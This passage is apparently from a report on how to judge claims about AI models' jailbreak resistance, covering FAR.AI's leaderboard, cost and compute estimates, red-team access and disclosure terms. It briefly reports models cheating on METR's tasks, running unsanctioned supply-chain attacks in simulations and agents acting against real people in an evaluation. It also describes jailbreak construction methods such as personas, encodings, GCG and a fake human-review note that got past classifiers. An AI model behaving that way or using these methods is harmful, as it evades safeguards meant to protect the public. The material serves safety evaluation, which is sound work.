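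Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5's new classifier blocked a known technique in over 99% of cases raises the same question. The figure supports the claim that Anthropic closed that particular hole. To find out whether it fixed the wider weakness, a tester would write fresh attacks that use the same idea in different words. If the classifier blocked 99% of the original prompts and 97% of the new ones, the fix would be fairly general. If it blocked only 60% of the new ones, Anthropic would mostly have patched the wording. (The 97% and 60% are invented.)

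Benchmark designers try to prevent contamination by keeping some prompts secret. MLCommons keeps a hidden set for its main safety benchmark and planned to do the same for version 1.0 of the jailbreak test. The plain prompts in version 0.5 came from a public practice set, but MLCommons didn't publish the attacks or name the papers they came from.

Keeping attacks secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are realistic and whether the judge graded them correctly. MLCommons privately describes its attacks to the owners of the systems it tests, so that they can fix the weaknesses before others exploit them. This is responsible, but an owner could block only those attacks and score better next time without making the system much safer. A benchmark that discloses its attacks this way needs new ones for each round, along with some old ones to keep the results comparable.

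OpenAI partly addressed this problem with Astra by taking half the test prompts from an attacker that hadn't supplied training data. This tests whether the refusals extend to an attacker the model hasn't trained against. But those prompts were also fixed before the test, and the attacker had been trying to break earlier models, not Astra. Adaptive tests can also become less informative if a vendor trains against the attacking program it later uses for evaluation, and Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat their automated attacks as a target. A vendor that reports a low attack success rate should therefore say whether its developers had access to the prompts, or to the program that wrote them, before the test.

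## Measuring the cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how much work it took to break each defense. That figure is more useful for comparing products, because skilled attackers seem to get through every defense eventually. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested.

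*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses "work factor", a term from older computer security, for the effort an adversary needs to breach a system. Testers have measured this effort in dollars, hours of expert time and computation.

### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, uses dollars. Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques instead of copying them, because vendors tend to patch the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The blocks come in four types:

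- 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example as a gap in a document that the model has to fill;
- 21 additions, such as a persona for the model to adopt;
- 17 transformations, such as encoding the text or turning it into an image;
- 6 follow-up messages, fixed in advance, that the attacker sends after the first reply.

A variant combines one core strategy with any selection of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. That allows more than 10^8 combinations, far too many to test, so the team drew 1,000 variants at random. One experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies evenly.

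All 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because searching against a live target for every variant would have cost too much. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are dangerous regardless of why someone asks, and half made the harmful intent plain. Each variant went through three stages, scored separately for every model and domain.

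| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 |

A variant that passed the last stage, with at least 75% success, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 tests per model, compared with 60,000 for the first stage. The screening saves a lot of money. If the judge is accurate, it also loses few good jailbreaks, since one that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass the first stage 97% of the time. With the error rates of FAR.AI's judge, which missed nearly a quarter of real successes, the pass rate falls to about 79%, so the test probably discarded some working jailbreaks early.

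### Results and the Minimal Standard

The table counts every jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. The last column shows the average amount FAR.AI spent on random search for each jailbreak it found.

| Model | Random variants (of 1,000) | Expert variants (of 500) | Cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 (estimated bound) |
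| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 (estimated bound) |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the variants to any model, so tailored variants might do even better. But the results of the two searches closely matched on which domains were weak on each model. Random search is therefore a reasonable way to locate a weakness, though it greatly understates how easily a skilled person could exploit it.

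In four of the five domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. In biology, neither search found one for Grok 4.5, although the expert's variants had included ten for Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result when it describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The cost estimates also list no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

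FAR.AI also used these attacks to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model passes if its guardrails prevent any known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds from reliably getting help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Passing means that the model has withstood one set of static attacks. Other developers already use the necessary defenses, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning, so a model that fails, as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, is missing protection that its competitors have.

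FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products. It would work as a minimum requirement, but only if the attacks keep changing, because FAR.AI has given the companies an unredacted report on the current ones.

### How the dollar estimates work

The $58 figure is FAR.AI's total spending on random search against Grok 4.5, which must have been about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost of the first find, for an attacker who takes variants in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests the survivors on many more and stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak:

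> expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy factor

The attacker makes an average of 8 + s × (103 − 8) attempts per variant, where s is the share of variants that pass the 8-request screening. Confirming a variant takes 103 requests in total, including the screening, to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on only 75%. The test then wrongly accepts the weaker jailbreak at most 5% of the time and recognizes the stronger one at least 80% of the time. The number of variants the attacker tries depends on how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool.

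In a hypothetical example, each request costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the screening, one variant in 50 is universal and the redundancy factor is 2. With an average of 17.5 requests per variant, the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $87.50. An attacker who skipped the screening and ran all 103 requests on every variant would expect to pay $515.

The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successful variants resemble each other. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. But the attacker they describe draws at random from a fixed pool, so similarity among the working variants doesn't change how quickly the attacker finds one on average. Similarity matters more to the vendor, who may be able to block all ten versions with one patch.

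| Expected cost of the first find | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Grok's weakest domain differs between the two ways of calculating cost. In the announcement it is cyber, at $24 per jailbreak found, but cyber is the most expensive of these four domains to break when measured by expected cost. The order of the models is much more stable. When the team varied the number of screening requests from 1 to 30, Grok's median cost across the domains ranged from $122 to $323 and Gemini's from $285 to $979, but Grok was always cheaper to break. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok 4.5 was easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro with these attacks, but much weaker evidence of how much a real attacker would spend to break either model.

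### What zero successes can show

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 or Sol, but some untested combinations might still work. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this bound as roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes.

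Since 0.3% of 10^8 combinations is 300,000, the random search can't rule out hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks, although the true number could be zero. Even 10,000 failures in a row would only lower the bound to 30,000. These figures treat every combination as equally likely to be drawn, which is only approximately true because FAR.AI sampled evenly across the core strategies.

The expert's 500 failures strengthen the result, but they can't simply be added to the 1,000 random draws because the expert didn't choose variants at random. On Grok 4.5, an expert variant was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal. If the expert had the same advantage on Fable 5, zero successes in 500 would put the share of working random variants below about 0.05%, or 50,000 combinations. Nobody knows whether the expert has the same advantage on a model where no tested variant worked.

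The same rule works for time. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If every hour was equally likely to produce one, we can be 95% confident that people like the participants would need an average of more than about 330 hours to find one. This bound doesn't apply to more skilled attackers.

FAR.AI's $14,000 bound also comes from the rule of three. Under the cost formula, testing ten times as many variants without success would raise the bound about tenfold, even if the guardrails stayed the same. A higher bound can therefore result from a more thorough search rather than a stronger product.

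Timm and colleagues give the same figure, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. The figure is also the same for the attacker who screens variants and the one who doesn't. Since the models have different prices and the two attackers make different numbers of attempts, the formula should produce different bounds. The shared figure can't show that Fable 5 and Sol are equally resistant, or that Grok's biology guardrails are as good as theirs.

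An attacker could spend less than $14,200, although the paper implies that this is the minimum. The rule of three puts a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will succeed sooner than average. If 0.3% of variants worked, about a quarter of attackers would find a working one within their first 100 tries.

Fable 5's result also depends on its biology classifier, which Anthropic has loosened since FAR.AI ran its tests in mid-July. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked all of them before the model answered. OpenAI's system blocked almost none of the chemical requests at that stage and left Sol to refuse them. FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't show how often either system wrongly refuses them.

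### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it elicits forbidden information with about the same accuracy as a similarly capable model without guardrails. In its best-known comparison, the institute used requests about biological misuse to test two unnamed systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Finding a jailbreak for the first system took ten minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second system required more than seven hours, and the red-teamer had to develop a new jailbreak.

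That is about a 40-fold increase, but it rests on one search per system, and search times depend heavily on luck. If they follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of success were the same in every minute, a single time of seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about two hours to more than 250. The evidence that the systems differ is stronger. If both were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time.

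The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent releases, so the comparison doesn't show that AI products in general became 40 times harder to break. The contrast Davies described, five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms, came from a single model. He also reported that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training with few resources and switch off any separate filter.

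More capable models weren't reliably harder to break either. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. The institute attributes most of the differences to the effort companies put into their guardrails.

In 2026, the institute tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card says was released with "our strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that these included tasks in which the model works as an agent over many turns. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the shorter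 time doesn't show that guardrails got worse.

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, at the end of June, and found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 variants. The two results are compatible because the institute's experts could develop a new attack, while FAR.AI recombined existing techniques. OpenAI had also updated the guardrails after the institute found its jailbreak, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. The institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

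For more recent models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. Estimating the cost of a jailbreak from these rates would require knowing the cost of each attempt and how much difficulty varies across requests. The rates also don't show how long it would take to find one jailbreak that works on most requests.

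### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. Each time a model processes text, the number of operations is roughly:

> operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes. The team adds up the operations performed by the target, the judge and any model that helps write the attack. The main result is the average computation used per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

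The study ran three attacks on ten open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with up to ten steps per HarmBench request. The attack that uses the least compute picks from ready-made templates. PAIR rewrites the prompt after each failure. GCG uses the most compute; it needs access to the target's internals and tries 128 candidate changes to a string of text at every step. The table shows some of the results in TFLOPs, or trillions of floating-point operations.

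| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | never reached half |
| Same Qwen3 model, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Extra safety training raised the cost of breaking the Qwen3 model with templates and PAIR, but it also let GCG succeed on more than half of the requests, which hadn't happened before the training. A vendor could therefore make the same training look like an improvement or a setback by reporting only one of these attacks. In the safety-trained model, the cost also varied by a factor of about five across types of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

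Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to GCG because breaking the 7-billion-parameter model took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest. But the larger model is about 14 times the size, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much computation, which accounts for most of the increase. GCG's success rate after ten steps is better evidence of resistance, since it fell from 99% to 73% as model size increased.

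The paper's absolute compute totals also warrant caution because, by its own formula, a single call to its judge takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than several of the totals it reports for an entire attack.

Counting operations lets testers compare very different attacks, whatever hardware they run on. But operations are hard to count for closed products, because outsiders usually don't know how many parameters the model has. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, instead measures the tokens an attack uses, including those used by helper models, and the time it takes, both of which an outside tester can record.

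### Skill, shared tools and reuse

The number of hours spent finding a jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the attacker was. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak, so seven hours is a poor estimate for the average attacker. FAR.AI's estimates are for an attacker with no special skill who tries variants at random. On Grok 4.5, such a person would need to try about 16 variants to find a universal jailbreak, while someone as good as FAR.AI's expert would usually succeed with the first or second. The amount of computation also depends on skill, because a skilled attacker knows which attack to choose. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, templates needed about one-eighteenth of the computation that GCG did.

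Shared tools can reduce the time and money attackers need, even if the product doesn't change. With a good public toolkit, a beginner might do in an hour what now takes an expert a day. FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the attempts but not the work of building the toolkit that generates and grades the variants. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without such a toolkit, the figures show which models are harder to break but not what a break would cost. The institute's hours also leave out the years its team spent developing methods.

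Attackers can also do the compute-heavy part of the work on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to develop attack strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then tried them on the much larger Qwen3 8B, which they treated as closed. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. Success rose quickly and then leveled off, so reusing strings from a small model took little compute but worked only to a limited extent.

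Reuse matters most, because all these measures describe the cost of finding a jailbreak once. The cost for each person who uses it is closer to:

> cost per user = cost of finding it / number of users + cost of using it

If a jailbreak cost $14,200 to find and 1,000 people used it, each person's share of the cost would be about $14. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model, so attackers didn't need to search for a new one. In the same evaluation, low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain.

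Evaluators should therefore also measure how hard a jailbreak is to use. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A jailbreak that took a month to find but works when pasted into a chat window could do more damage than one found in an hour that only an expert can use.

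A vendor that hosts its own model can limit reuse of a jailbreak by finding and blocking it. If the vendor patches it within a day, the next attacker may have to find a new one, while a jailbreak that stays open for a year can spread to thousands of people. A claim that a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work to find is much more informative if the vendor also states how quickly it detects and blocks new ones. Vendors can't block jailbreaks in copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

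## Independent red teams: access, terms and independence

Few buyers can spend seven hours of expert time, or several thousand dollars, looking for a universal jailbreak in a product they are considering, so most rely on reports from outside testers. A report's value depends on what the vendor let the testers do and what it let them say.

### What an outside team needs

A team that tests a claim about a product needs access to the product with the guardrails its customers will face. This is hard to arrange before a launch because the guardrails are still changing. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organizations an interface that mirrored the product, and for more than a month it changed the safeguards in response to their findings. This helps fix weaknesses, but it is a poor way to measure those that remain because the testers have attacked several versions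 of the system. To back a claim about the released version, a vendor has to freeze it and let someone attack it again.

The team also needs to send many queries. The first screening stage of FAR.AI's leaderboard alone took 60,000 requests per model. If a vendor banned an account after every 100 harmful requests (an invented figure), that stage would use up 600 accounts. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company switched off account bans while UK AISI attacked the biology guardrails of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.

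Testers who are exempt from account bans can search more thoroughly, but their tests no longer measure the whole defense. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that, by the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of flags or the number that leads to a ban, so readers can't work out how many accounts an attacker would need. The argument also covers only the person who develops the jailbreak, and someone who receives a finished one may set off very few flags. A vendor could find the number of accounts needed with little effort by running its ban system in the background during the test and recording when it would have closed each account.

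Testers work faster if they can see what stopped them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers live scores from its classifiers, so they could tell whether a change of wording had brought them closer to getting through. The company also supplied versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defenses. The unprotected version also gave them a baseline for judging whether a jailbreak left the model's abilities intact.

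One of OpenAI's internal tests of Sol shows what testers can learn by switching off a layer of safeguards. With the blocking system off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best universal jailbreak from the company's automated search. It solved 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With all safeguards on, it solved 10.0% under the same jailbreak, which means the blocking system stopped about 88% of what would otherwise have worked. After further fixes, the figure for this one jailbreak fell to 0%. An outsider with an ordinary account could have measured the 10.0%, but not how much of the resistance came from the blocking system.

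The table sets out what a team can conclude from each kind of access.

| Access | If the team succeeds | If the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | A customer could do the same | The product held for that budget, or bans cut the search short |
| Same product, no bans | The attack works, but a real attacker might lose the account first | Stronger evidence, because the search could run its course |
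| Sight of which layer blocked each request | The weakness is real, but attackers may need longer to find it | Stronger still, because real attackers know less |
| One layer switched off | The other layers can fail, though the full product may hold | The other layers are enough against those attacks |
| Model without guardrails | The guardrails have something dangerous to hold back | The model may simply lack the ability |

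### Tests with relaxed filters

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that they wouldn't interrupt the other's tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini.

A customer who tried a weapons-related attack on Opus 4 might also have faced Anthropic's classifiers, so an attack that succeeds with those classifiers relaxed is weak evidence about the product. Failure under the same conditions is more informative, because adding classifiers should only make the same attack harder.

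Rival AI companies have the skill to test each other's models and a motive to find faults. But if two companies test each other, both also have a reason to be lenient, and neither is a neutral judge of whose models did better.

Vendors are quick to mention relaxed filters when a result is unwelcome. After its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI pointed out that the reduced safeguards "did not reflect ordinary deployment". In one of those evaluations, UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. OpenAI's caveat is fair, but it applies equally to good results such as Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, which also came from a model without its outer guardrails.

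### Government institutes as testers

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had some of the deepest access that vendors have described. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and AISI announced both evaluations on its own blog. The two institutes tested guardrails in 2025, and the companies published the findings.

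Anthropic reported that government testers had found several ways past early versions of its classifiers. One was to add a false note that a human had already reviewed the content, a weakness Anthropic patched. Another was a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, and Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system in response. The testers also built a program that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

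UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content pass without any moderation check. Testing a classifier alone would not have exposed those gaps.

CAISI studied an early version of ChatGPT Agent and then attacked the released one. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

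Both companies published these concrete findings voluntarily, but neither reported how many hours or attempts the institutes had spent, or who had reviewed its post before publication. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which is a few paragraphs long, confirms that the institute had in-depth access and refers readers to the companies' websites for the details. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, did the same. The public therefore learned the government testers' findings from the companies they had tested.

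AISI publishes unwelcome results under its own name, including in Davies's talk on jailbreaks. In September 2026, less than a month after Astra's release, it reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That finding concerns the model's own conduct rather than jailbreaks, but it suggests that AISI can criticize a named product soon after launch.

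OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI, a government body, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long exploit-development tasks with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

All this testing depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as events in 2026 showed, of the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them, with the stated aim of securing American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The administration had dropped the request by mid-October, according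 to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A buyer therefore can't assume that the institute tested a model just because it tested the previous one. The institute is also expanding the range of companies it works with, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

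### Payment, repeat business and selective quotation

A vendor that hires a red team chooses the team, sets its task and decides whether to hire it again. OpenAI prefers testers who have worked with it over many launches, because they already know its policies and safeguards. This makes them better attackers, but it also means they could lose a regular client. OpenAI's account of the private testing of Sol doesn't mention payment or name the four organizations, so readers can't look up their methods or record.

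Nonprofits can have similar ties. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI, and it also publishes the leaderboard on which OpenAI's Sol shared the best result with a competitor's model. Given that shared result and the leaderboard's public methods, there is no obvious sign of favoritism, but readers should still know about the relationship.

The red-teamer Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe the limits of a tester's influence in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. They also think developers have an incentive to play down severity, since companies like to boast that their models withstood outside attack.

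Selective quotation can mislead even if every tester is honest. Suppose a vendor hires five teams, each with a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them finds nothing is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If the vendor quotes only that team, its statement is true but gives almost no evidence that the guardrails are robust. A vendor should therefore say how many teams it hired and report on all of them.

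A vendor's summary is less of a problem if the tester also publishes a full report. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI summarized an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, labeled the summary as its own and linked to METR's report. METR had found so much cheating on its tasks that it didn't consider its main measurement robust. OpenAI added a more favorable explanation, that the cheating may reflect the model's training to be persistent and follow instructions. Readers can compare the two documents and separate METR's finding from OpenAI's interpretation. They can't do this for UK AISI's jailbreak tests of the same model, because the institute's blog lists no posts about them.

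### Why vendors want confidentiality

Vendors have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the company has blocked it, and a detailed description of the guardrails helps attackers find new ones. OpenAI says it left details out of the public GPT-5.6 card to avoid helping attackers find jailbreaks. It also withheld some of its scenarios for novel biological weapons, because publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge, but showed them to selected outsiders.

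The confidentiality terms of some testing programs go further. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks, which forbid participants to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether a tester who has signed such terms may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

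The first reason for secrecy largely disappears once a company has fixed the jailbreak, although other vendors may still be exposed. The second applies to prompts and designs. Neither reason justifies preventing a tester from saying, three months later, that the team found four universal jailbreaks in 200 hours and the vendor blocked all four. Without such statements, readers can't tell whether a lack of published findings means that testers found nothing or that they agreed not to talk.

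### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a product, but looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. Researchers who do so in good faith risk losing their accounts and may face legal action. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow disclosure rules. It also proposed that companies promise not to suspend those people's accounts, and that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies for this second protection.

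The second promise matters as much as the first for testing resistance to persistent manipulation, because a researcher who loses the account after 50 attempts can't measure what happens after 1,000. It is also harder to give, because a vendor can't easily tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's, and criminals would claim to be researchers if that kept their accounts open. Having someone outside the company vet researchers in advance addresses this, but it excludes people without an institution behind them.

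In 2025, Longpre and a larger group followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programs with broad scope and legal protection, and a shared center to pass reports on to every affected company.

By August 2026, vendors had adopted little of this. The table summarizes the reporting routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

| Vendor | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
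|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; researchers may publish after coordinating the timing, and may tell other vendors |
| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Bounty program, by application | Confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, weapons-related jailbreaks | Bounty program, by application | Confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
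| SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None; its disclosure program excludes jailbreaks | None |

Anthropic opened its cyber route after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, which suggests that outside pressure influenced the decision more than the danger of the jailbreaks did. A vendor that accepts jailbreak reports doesn't necessarily permit researchers to look for jailbreaks, and the table doesn't show which vendors promise not to sue or ban researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name no company that makes that promise to jailbreak researchers in general. They warn that existing safe-harbor terms may not apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programs that include those terms.

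In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies may ignore such reports partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They acknowledge that an understaffed safety team could also explain the silence.

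Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure program, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if fixes do take a long time, Google would still benefit from knowing which jailbreaks work.

Their own proposals start with changes each company could make immediately. Confidentiality agreements would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected vendors. Companies would publish their rules for grading severity, accept reports all year and, ideally, let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

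Later, a central body would receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company at the same time and publish how long each took to respond. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process.

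The comparison with software is limited because a software company can usually say when it has fixed a bug, while a jailbreak may work again after a small change of wording. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, publishing it when four have blocked it exposes the fifth. If it also works on a model that people have already downloaded, there may never be a safe time to publish the prompt. A central body could still publish how many jailbreaks it received and how quickly companies responded, which is what someone checking a resistance claim would most want to know.

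### Questions for "independently tested"

In its overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI credits a program of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". A reader who sees a phrase like this can ask the vendor the questions below. The answers shown come from OpenAI's fuller account of the outside jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6.

| Question | Four private teams | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the testers, and who paid them? | No names, no mention of payment | A government body |
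| Which version did they attack? | A copy of the product that changed during testing | Several versions, with fixes between rounds |
| What could they see that a customer can't? | The monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | The same, plus the exact policy wording |
| How hard did they try? | More than a month; no hours or attempts | No total, though jailbreaks often took only hours |
| What did they find? | An unknown number of problems, all fixed before launch | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
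| Did they attack the final version and fail? | No answer | No answer; the institute expected to find more |
| Did any other outside team test the guardrails? | No answer | No answer |
| Who wrote the public account? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Were the testers free to publish their own? | No answer | No answer |

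## Bug bounties and public challenges

In a bug bounty, a vendor offers a reward for breaking its product, which opens testing to a wider group than a red team the vendor chooses itself. Software companies have long paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, and AI companies now do the same for jailbreaks. If nobody wins the reward, the company can cite the bounty as evidence that its guardrails resist attack, as Anthropic did at Fable 5's launch.

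A software bounty usually accepts any serious flaw, but a jailbreak bounty sets a specific task. The company writes a short list of harmful questions and gives entrants access to the guarded model. To win the full reward, an entrant has to find a single prompting method that gets detailed answers to every question. The company also decides who may enter, how detailed the answers must be, how much it will pay and whether entrants may discuss what they found. All of these rules affect what it means if nobody wins.

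### Anthropic's invited bounty

The best-documented example tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. A model generates examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty on an early version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bounty ran through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties.

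Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, choosing them mostly by having another Claude model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. The team counted 183 invitees as active, meaning they each sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

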